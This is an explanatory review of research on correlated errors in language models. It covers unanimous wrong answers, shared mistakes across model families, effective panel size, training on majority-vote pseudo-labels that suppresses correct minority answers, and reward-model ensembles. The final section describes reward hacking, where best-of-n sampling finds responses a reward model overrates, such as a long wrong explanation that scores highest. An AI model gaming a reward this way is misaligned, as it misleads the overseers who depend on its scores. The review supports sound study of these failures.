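Sometimes all of a model's sampled answers agree and are wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and, if they disagree, retrieves documents and tries again. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the eight answers agreed before any retrieval on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which is written for specialists, the model's overall accuracy was close to guessing, but it still gave eight identical answers to 29% of the questions,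 and 79.0% of those answers were wrong.

When a model's answers are unanimous but wrong, there is no minority to recover, and vote counts can't be used to distinguish them from unanimous correct answers. Wang, Wang and Yang therefore challenged each unanimous answer with new evidence. They had the model write search queries that would support other options, retrieved documents, and asked for eight new answers with the documents in view. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% where it had been right.

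The content of the documents seems to have caused the changes. On MedQA, an instruction to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones. Relevant documents with a neutral instruction changed 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the correct ones.

But correct answers were much more common, so those last two rates amount to 12 wrong answers and about 23 correct ones. A system that switched its answer after every successful challenge would discard nearly twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, and some of its replacements for the wrong ones would be wrong too. The test is more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. Combined with a check on whether the eight explanations supported each other, it let the system answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

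Larger models don't necessarily make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 random samples all meant the same thing. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A second model could have exposed most of them. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

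### Different models, the same mistake

The 9.6% seems to conflict with the best-known study of errors across models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used stored answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both had answered wrongly. The average was 60% on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace, compared with 33% and 12.7% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

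These figures measure something different from Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Kim and colleagues counted only cases in which both models were wrong, whereas the 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Tan's questions also had free-text answers, so mistakes could vary more, and an error counted as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. A second model often avoids the first one's mistake, but when both are wrong on a multiple-choice test, they often choose the same wrong answer.

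Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement on errors varied with the models' characteristics. On HuggingFace, estimated agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher between models with the same base architecture. Even after they accounted for these factors, predicted agreement was about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13 points higher on Helm when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

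Two more accurate models are both wrong on fewer questions than two less accurate ones, but when both are wrong, they more often give the same wrong answer. One possible reason is that, as models improve, they first stop making careless mistakes, which differ from model to model, and still miss questions that have a tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

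When most models make the same mistake, a minority can still answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models took a multiple-choice test, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of the questions.

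### How many votes is a panel worth?

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For *k* voters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, it is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where respondents can also resemble each other. Averaging *k* independent errors of equal variance divides that variance by *k*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, because each error is correlated with the *k* − 1 others. Dividing *k* by this factor gives the effective number of voters, meaning the number of independent voters whose average would have the same variance. This number is *k* when *r* = 0 and 1 when *r* = 1. For any positive *r*, it can't exceed 1/*r*, however many voters are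 added.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=\frac{9}{4.128}\approx 2.18$$

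votes. Five models already gave 1.96, and at this correlation no panel could exceed about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, against 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the same models made independent errors, the vote was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. They agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts, about 29, were wrong. On the other 22 or so of the 51, the models were split between the two wrong labels. The vote was wrong on 280 items, so on about 229 of them at least one model chose the right label but was outvoted.

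"Wrong" here means different from the most common label among 100 human annotators. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these errors are defensible readings. Annotator disagreement doesn't explain the low number of effective votes, which was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was 1.99 on a separate task with fixed answers, in which the models picked the better of two responses.

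In forecasting, a high error correlation can exaggerate how much models share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. By the formula, the three models are worth 1.18 independent votes. But even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors, because if they all correctly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, they all miss by the same amount. The difference between models and humans is therefore more informative than the 0.77 itself, if the two sets of questions were equally hard to predict.

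The formula also uses only correlations between pairs, which don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Take three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, so their effective number of votes is three. Suppose that on each question either exactly one model or all three are wrong, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Then all three fail on a quarter of the questions, and the majority is right on the rest. If instead either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, with the four patterns again equally common, at least one model is always right. But the majority is right on only a quarter of the questions, because two wrong models outvote the correct one on the rest.

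Josef Chen proves that, for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine the share of questions that every model gets wrong (100% minus coverage). Any method that returns one of the models' answers will also get those questions wrong. On MATH-500, all 67 models in Chen's pool, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The best single model was right on 83.6% of the problems, so a perfect method of choosing among the answers could gain 11.2 percentage points.

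### Proposed causes

The most common explanation is that models learn the same mistakes from the same text. This is plausible because developers train on much of the same public web, but the evidence is indirect. None of the studies described here trained otherwise identical models on separate data to see whether the shared errors disappeared. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause the errors, and say that controlled experiments are still needed.

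The pattern across companies is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same company than between two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Choosing models from different companies would not have made that panel much more independent.

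Some shared errors seem to come from shared habits of problem-solving. Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, read all six GPQA questions on which four models from different families were marked as giving the same wrong answer. On a physics problem about a particle accelerator, all four made the same assumption about how the particle gains energy and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. On a chemistry problem, all four gave an energy per mole where the key gave the same quantity per gram, which is arguably not a chemistry mistake. On two of the six questions, the models were correct, but the grading software failed to recognise their answer because it was in a different format.

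Faulty questions are another cause of apparent agreement on errors. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question, that all 37 models in an older comparison had answered wrongly. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer. In six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. When nearly all models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a faulty key may therefore be a likelier explanation than a shared misconception. Most shared errors are less extreme, however, and faulty keys probably don't explain them. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

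Ding tested more directly whether models agree because they prefer an option's position, by shuffling the options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's majority vote chose the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, while an even spread would be 25%. So position accounts for part of the agreement within these models.

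Position bias accounts for much less of the agreement between models. When Kohli reversed the order of the labels, the effective number of votes fell only from 2.18 to 2.15. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain letters, but this pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A model can also favor an option for its content, regardless of position. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time.

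Training may also concentrate a model's probability on one answer. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give responses that people prefer. Ding suggests that this further training makes a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right. GPT-4.1's high agreement fits this explanation, but testing it properly would require comparing the same model before and after the further training, which Ding didn't do.

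Althoubi found that reasoning makes a single model's wrong answers match more often. In Kohli's panel, asking for written reasoning also raised the correlation between different models from 0.391 to 0.456 and lowered the vote's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### When agreement across model families works

Votes from different models can still be much better than votes from repeated samples of one model. Ning Liu had Qwen3-235B produce 12 candidate answers to each problem and compared several ways of choosing among them. In the cross-family method, Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and the method chose the candidate that matched the most of their answers. It was the best method on all seven benchmarks, apart from an oracle that always picks a correct candidate if there is one.

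| Benchmark | Vote over 12 samples | Cross-family choice | Oracle | All four models give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
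| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

The last column helps to explain the method's success. The four models never agreed on a wrong answer to the AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, so a correct answer could win with few votes. They agreed on a wrong answer to one in seven MMLU-Pro questions. A unanimous answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro. Unanimous errors were slightly more common on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, than on GPQA, so the division isn't simply between mathematics and other subjects.

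Ning Liu attributes the cross-family method's advantage to less correlated errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in one family, and 0.47 across families. But the method also adds three models, which may simply be better at the problems than Qwen. In a comparison that held the models' accuracy equal, different models still beat repeated samples by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, or four or five of its 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

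The multiple-choice results need more caution. The cross-family method scored 46.2% on MMLU-Pro, but Josef Chen measured 85.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample of the same benchmark. A gap that large suggests a problem with the prompts or the grading. Chen had to correct a similar problem after software misread answers and distorted one model's accuracy by 26 points. The same grader scored every method in Liu's comparison, so the ranking may well hold, but some of the unanimous answers marked wrong on MMLU-Pro were probably correct. The results from Helm and from Colombian law are better evidence that models choose the same wrong answers on multiple-choice tests.

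Josef Chen found what looks like the opposite pattern. When 79 GPQA questions were multiple-choice, almost none stumped every model. When the same questions had no options, every model failed on ten of them (12.7%). This is compatible with the earlier finding because Chen counted questions that every model got wrong, whether or not their wrong answers matched. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess the correct letter, even if most of the others choose the same wrong one. Without options, lucky guesses are rare, so it is more common for no model to give the correct answer.

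Mixing models can also lower accuracy if some are much weaker than others. Josef Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On average, a panel's vote was 10 points less accurate than its best member on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix of questions. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed panel of three beat three samples from the best model, but only by 2.7 points on average.

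Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why accuracy can matter more than variety. They studied pairs of readers that judge whether claims are true. If the two readers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two readers each accept 20% of false claims and *r* = 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping *r* at 0.36 and lowering each reader's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

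Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations, within and across model families, by applying simple classifiers to the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell.

The company that made a model may be a poor guide to how its errors differ from those of other models. To find a better one, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' responses together. The program can save space this way when the responses share patterns of wording and structure.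 After adjusting for response length and character frequency, they found that pairs of models whose responses had less in common also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Panels of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other panels of similar accuracy. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed.

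## What happens to rare correct answers when a model is trained on its own majority vote?

Voting at answer time leaves the model unchanged, so a correct answer that loses the vote can still appear on the next run, and a better selection method could pick it. Some developers also train the model on the result of the vote. Each round of training then makes the winning answer more likely and the other answers less likely, so a correct answer that keeps losing can disappear from the model's output.

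*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, the best-known method of this kind. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it produces highly rewarded outputs more often. For a mathematics problem, the reward usually depends on whether a response matches a known answer. Zuo and colleagues used no answer key, and they trained models on the same benchmark questions they later tested them on, which is why the name refers to test time.

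For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answers and counts them. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training uses as the correct answer whether or not it is correct. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then uses 32 of the 64 responses to update the model. When the question comes up again, the updated model writes new responses, and a new vote sets the pseudo-label. Zuo and colleagues made ten passes through MATH-500 and 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

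### A simplified example

A simplified calculation illustrates how this loop can suppress a correct answer. It changes the probabilities of the model's answers directly, whereas the real algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. In this example, a model initially gives one wrong answer with probability 0.45, the correct answer with probability 0.40, and other answers with a total probability of 0.15. Each round multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^0.5 (about 1.65), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

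| Round | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.310 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 0.226 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.156 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The probability of the correct answer falls from 0.40 to about 0.31 after the first round and 0.23 after the second. After ten rounds, the model gives it about six times in a thousand, although it began only five percentage points behind the most common answer.

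The table assumes that the more likely answer always wins the vote. With 64 random samples, the correct answer would win the first vote about a third of the time, and its probability would then rise to 0.52. But if the wrong answer wins the first vote, the correct one has about a 1% chance of winning the second. When two answers start with similar probabilities, luck in the first few rounds can decide which one survives.

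The calculation also treats each question separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one can change its answers to another. A correct minority answer can become the majority this way, even after losing several votes.

### Average accuracy and coverage

Majority-vote training often produces large gains in accuracy. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. Gains on the science questions of GPQA Diamond were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points there. Training on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the others, so the model wasn't only memorising its own answers.

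Some of the improvement comes from giving final answers that the grading software can read, which has little to do with reasoning. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on 370 MATH-500 questions with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The share of responses without a readable final answer fell from about 33% before training to less than 2% after.

Much of the rest comes from making the model give its majority answer more consistently. This makes single answers more accurate on problems where the majority is right, but it can remove correct answers on other problems. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and sampled 32 responses to each problem before and after training.

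| Qwen3-1.7B on AMC problems | Single answer | Majority vote | Coverage (32 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
| Trained on its majority vote | 56.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Trained on the true answers | 64.6% | 77.5% | 92.5% |

Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by ten points, but the number of problems with at least one correct response fell from 36 to 31. Training on the true answers raised accuracy without this loss, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the drop.

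Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a more extreme result on the same 40 problems. After majority-vote training, its single answers were right 49.5% of the time and its coverage was 50.0%. It was therefore right almost every time on 20 problems and wrong in all 32 responses on the other 20. Sampling this model repeatedly and selecting answers with a perfect verifier would improve its accuracy by almost nothing. The same model trained on the true answers reached 95.0% coverage.

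The loss can extend to questions outside the training set. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 and tested it on AMC problems. Single-answer accuracy rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, while coverage with 16 responses fell from 67.5% to 54.2%. But in Shen and colleagues' run on MATH-500, coverage rose from 89% to 93%, perhaps partly because more responses had readable answers.

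### Problems that a model stops solving

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked accuracy on each problem while training three small models. They measured starting accuracy as the average share of correct responses over the first three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and final accuracy as the average over the last five. They counted a problem as degraded if its starting accuracy was at least 50% and then fell by more than 20 percentage points, and as learned if its accuracy rose from below 15% to at least 50%.

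Across all three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, performance degraded on 21.6% of problems, and the models newly learned 0.7%. Results on MATH-500 varied greatly by model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

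The overall degradation rate of 21.6% mostly reflects one weak model. Across three models and 530 problems, about 343 of the 1,590 cases degraded, and 269 of those were Llama on MATH-500. Qwen3-4B gained 36 points of accuracy and degraded on only four problems.

Lin and colleagues stress that degraded problems outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1, but their definitions exaggerate the imbalance. A fall from 90% to 55% counts as degradation, while a rise from 20% to 100% doesn't count as learning. The starting accuracy also includes any improvement made before the third checkpoint.

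The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The share of problems in each category and the average decline in each imply a final accuracy of at most about 31%, but the table reports 52.1%. The two figures may come from different points in training. Haoyu Wang, Ru Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained this Llama model on MATH-500, using a modified method, in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. After their training, it still solved about 90% of the problems that its majority vote had solved at the start. The 53.8% is therefore weak evidence of how much a model typically loses, although in both studies the model stopped solving some problems it could solve before.

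Lin and colleagues' data on timing fit the simplified example. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama got worse at or never mastered, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the "correct-answer extinction window".

During this period, the majority answer often changes from one round to the next. Correct answers made up 41.1% of Llama's samples while the majority answer was changing often, and 3.3% once it had settled. A program can track these changes without an answer key. But the majority answer also settles when the model settles on the right answer, so settling alone doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

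The losses were largest on problems that were moderately hard for the model, where we would also expect the most correct minority answers. Llama could solve almost none of the AIME 2025 problems before training, so it had little to lose there.

### How a wrong pseudo-label can give mostly correct rewards

Training can work even if wrong pseudo-labels are common on hard problems, partly because a wrong pseudo-label can still give most responses the correct reward. A wrong response should get zero, and it does unless it matches the pseudo-label. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong pseudo-label a "lucky hit".

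If the pseudo-label is wrong, the rewards are wrong only for the responses that match it (a share *m*) and the correct responses (a share *c*), so the share of correct rewards is 1 − *m* − *c*. For example, among 32 responses, the most common wrong answer might appear six times, the correct answer twice, and other wrong answers 24 times in total. The vote then picks the wrong answer, but 24 of the 32 rewards (75%) are correct.

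Shen and colleagues give an example in which the rewards are much less accurate. Out of 32 responses, 18 share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four give other wrong answers. Only those last four responses, 12.5% of the total, get the right reward. As with voting itself, the damage depends on whether the wrong answers agree with each other.

The size of each update matters too. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each response with the others to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share *f* of the responses earn the reward, the resulting score is

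$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\ \text{for a rewarded response, and}\ -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}\ \text{for an unrewarded one.}$$

A response that earns zero reward therefore gets a negative score, which makes the model less likely to produce it. In Shen and colleagues' example, each of the 18 wrong responses scores +0.88 and each of the ten correct ones scores −1.13. In the scattered example, each of the six wrong responses scores +2.08 and each of the two correct ones scores −0.48. Yan and colleagues warn that weak majorities get unusually large updates for this reason. Each rewarded response does get a larger update, but fewer responses are rewarded. The rewarded responses' scores add up to 12.5 in the scattered example and 15.9 in Shen and colleagues' example, so the stronger wrong majority is still reinforced more overall.

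Because of these lucky hits, reward accuracy can be high even when training reinforces wrong answers. In Shen and colleagues' MATH-500 run, 94.7% of rewards were correct in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15. By then, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong responses. In the Llama run on AMC problems, wrong responses received 48% of the rewards. Only 221 of the correct responses, or 1.4%, went unrewarded. This low count is not reassuring, because a model that has settled on a wrong answer produces few correct responses that could go unrewarded.

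When a question has several correct answers, even a correct pseudo-label can suppress the others. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this case, where training has to estimate which answers are correct and also preserve different correct answers.

### Why more samples don't correct a wrong majority

Haoyu Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in pseudo-labels. One is sampling noise, where the vote over a limited number of responses picks an answer other than the model's most likely one. The other is a wrong underlying majority, where the model's most likely answer is itself wrong. As with voting at answer time, sampling more responses reduces the noise but doesn't change the underlying majority. If that majority is wrong, noise helps, because the correct answer can only win the vote through noise.

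Haoyu Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 responses per question on AMC problems. More responses made the pseudo-labels and the model's accuracy steadier during training. The share of questions whose underlying majority answer is wrong can still rise or fall as the model learns.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on its own majority votes on AIME 2025, its accuracy fell to zero while agreement among its responses rose towards 100%. Almost all of the majority answers used as training labels were wrong from the start. Someone who watched only the agreement would have thought the training was going well.

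Such failures were a minority of their results. They applied standard majority-vote training to five small models on six benchmarks. They scored the final checkpoint because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs, fell in four and collapsed in three. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had the worst of the four declines, dropping from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro.

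Their own method makes smaller updates when the vote is weak. It also stores the model's responses when they all agree, and trains on them again if a later vote favours a different answer. It reached 45.3% on those MMLU-Pro questions, and matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of the 30 runs. But it addresses only sampling noise, and storing unanimous answers can preserve a mistake as easily as a correct answer.

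### Rewarding minority answers and withholding rewards

The most direct remedy is to give some reward to answers that lose the vote. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any losing answer that gets at least eight of 32 votes, but only while the majority answer is still changing often. The correct answer would qualify in the example with 18 wrong and ten correct responses. An answer that appears once in a hundred samples would not, so the method does not protect the rarest correct answers.

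This change alone raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 42.3% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.5% for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues then added two measures, which shrink the rewards while the majority is unstable and skip many updates once a contested answer has become dominant. The averages rose to 29.2%, 45.5% and 59.7%. On MATH-500, the share of problems on which Llama degraded fell from 53.8% to 24.0%, though the share it newly learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. Giving the minority rewards more weight made the results worse, because wrong answers can also get eight votes.

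Another option is to withhold positive reward when agreement is weak. Yan and colleagues accept a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. In the simplified example at the start of this section, the wrong answer leads by 45% to 40%, so it would get no positive reward. The rule would not help in Shen and colleagues' example, where the wrong answer has 56% of the votes and leads by 25 points.

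Yan and colleagues also penalise an answer if it gets less than 12.5% of the votes and the model was more uncertain than average while writing the responses that led to it. The second condition is meant to spare rare correct answers. On AIME 2024, average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.208 for correct responses and 0.288 for incorrect ones. When Yan and colleagues penalised rare answers regardless of uncertainty, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 8.4% to 3.6%.

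With 32 responses per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.9% on AIME 2025 after training with the full method, compared with 16.8% after standard majority-vote training. The difference is about three problems out of 30. With 64 responses, the gain was 3.8 points.

Withholding rewards can lower accuracy, because the model learns less from questions without a pseudo-label. On Minerva, a set of problems that require knowledge of physics, Qwen2.5-3B reached 29.5% with the method and 31.6% with standard training. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower score to widely scattered answers, some of them the same answer in different forms, which seldom reached the threshold. The same strict rule prevented a collapse in the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 41.6% on Minerva with their method. Standard training of that model was unstable, and its accuracy peaked at 14.5% before falling.

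### Checking answers before rewarding them

A verifier can sometimes detect that a decisive majority is wrong, which can't be determined from vote counts alone. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a second small model to turn each solution into a short Python program. If running the program produces the solution's final answer, that solution counts as several votes.

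In the example with 18 wrong and ten correct responses, suppose a verified solution counts as five votes instead of one. If the verifier approves five of the correct responses and two of the wrong ones, the correct answer gets 30 votes and the wrong answer gets 26. If it approves three of the wrong ones, the two answers tie. The verifier has to approve correct solutions much more often than wrong ones, but it doesn't need to be very accurate.

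This method beat standard majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Most gains were between one and four points. The largest was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. When that model served as its own verifier, it scored 16.7%, so most of its gain depended on the second model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, self-checking worked nearly as well as using the second model.

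The results were better still on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Before training, a model solved 52.1% of these puzzles. Standard majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver to check answers raised it to 78.5%. On the mathematics problems, the verifier was right only about 73% of the time, so discarding every solution that failed the check worked less reliably than giving extra votes to those that passed.

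Programs can't check every kind of answer, so a model may have to judge the reasoning. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. Their method has the model compare the rival solutions and choose the pseudo-label. Shen and colleagues object that a model may repeat its mistakes when it judges its own answers, so they train a separate verifier on a small set of questions with known answers, giving extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. If the verifier rejects the majority answer, it checks the second most common one. If it rejects both, no response gets a reward.

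For the AMC problems, the verifier was trained with answers to 30 questions from another year. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 60.0% over three training runs with this verifier, compared with 55.4% for majority-vote training and 64.7% for training on the true answers. In the run reported in most detail, coverage rose from 90.0% to 92.5% instead of falling to 77.5%.

On one MATH-500 question, the correct answer was 1, but the model usually answered 3. The verifier rejected 3 and rewarded 1 in three early rounds, after which 1 became the majority answer. By the end of training, 24 of 32 responses were correct, whereas the model trained on its own majority vote answered 3 every time. Shen and colleagues chose this case because the contrast was large. On another question, the verifier rejected the wrong majority answer in all eight rounds but never approved a replacement, and the model didn't learn the correct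 answer.

Across the whole MATH-500 run, the verifier replaced the majority answer with a minority answer 73 times, and 48 of those replacements were correct. It rejected a wrong majority and left the question without a pseudo-label 357 times. It also withheld the reward from 99 correct majorities. The full method scored 70.5%, a version that never checked the runner-up scored 70.0%, and majority-vote training scored 69.6%. The difference between the first two was too small to rule out chance, so this run doesn't show that recovering correct minority answers improved on rejecting wrong majorities alone.

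## Do reward-model ensembles reject good but unusual responses?

Majority-vote training needs final answers that a program can compare. Many requests have no such answer, since two good summaries of the same article may not share a single sentence. For these requests, developers usually train a reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model's scores until they predict which response people prefer. In the standard version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

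$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance.

A developer can then use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or generate *n* responses and return the one with the highest score (best-of-*n* sampling). Both methods search for high scores, so they also find responses that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model to choose among solutions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote to GSM8K problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of solutions per problem rose to 512. On one problem, the highest-scoring of 1,000 solutions was a long, step-by-step explanation with the wrong answer.

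Combining several reward models is a natural defence against the errors of any one of them. If they make different mistakes, a response that one overrates will probably get lower scores from the others. When the models disagree about a response, its final score depends on how the developer combines the individual scores.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If *k* reward models give a response the scores *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, the combined score is one of

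$$\text{mean:}\quad \bar{R}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i$$

$$\text{minimum:}\quad \min_i R_i$$

$$\text{variance penalty:}\quad \bar{R}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)^2$$

The minimum is high only if every model gives a high score. The variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the models' scores from their mean, so it subtracts more when the models disagree more.

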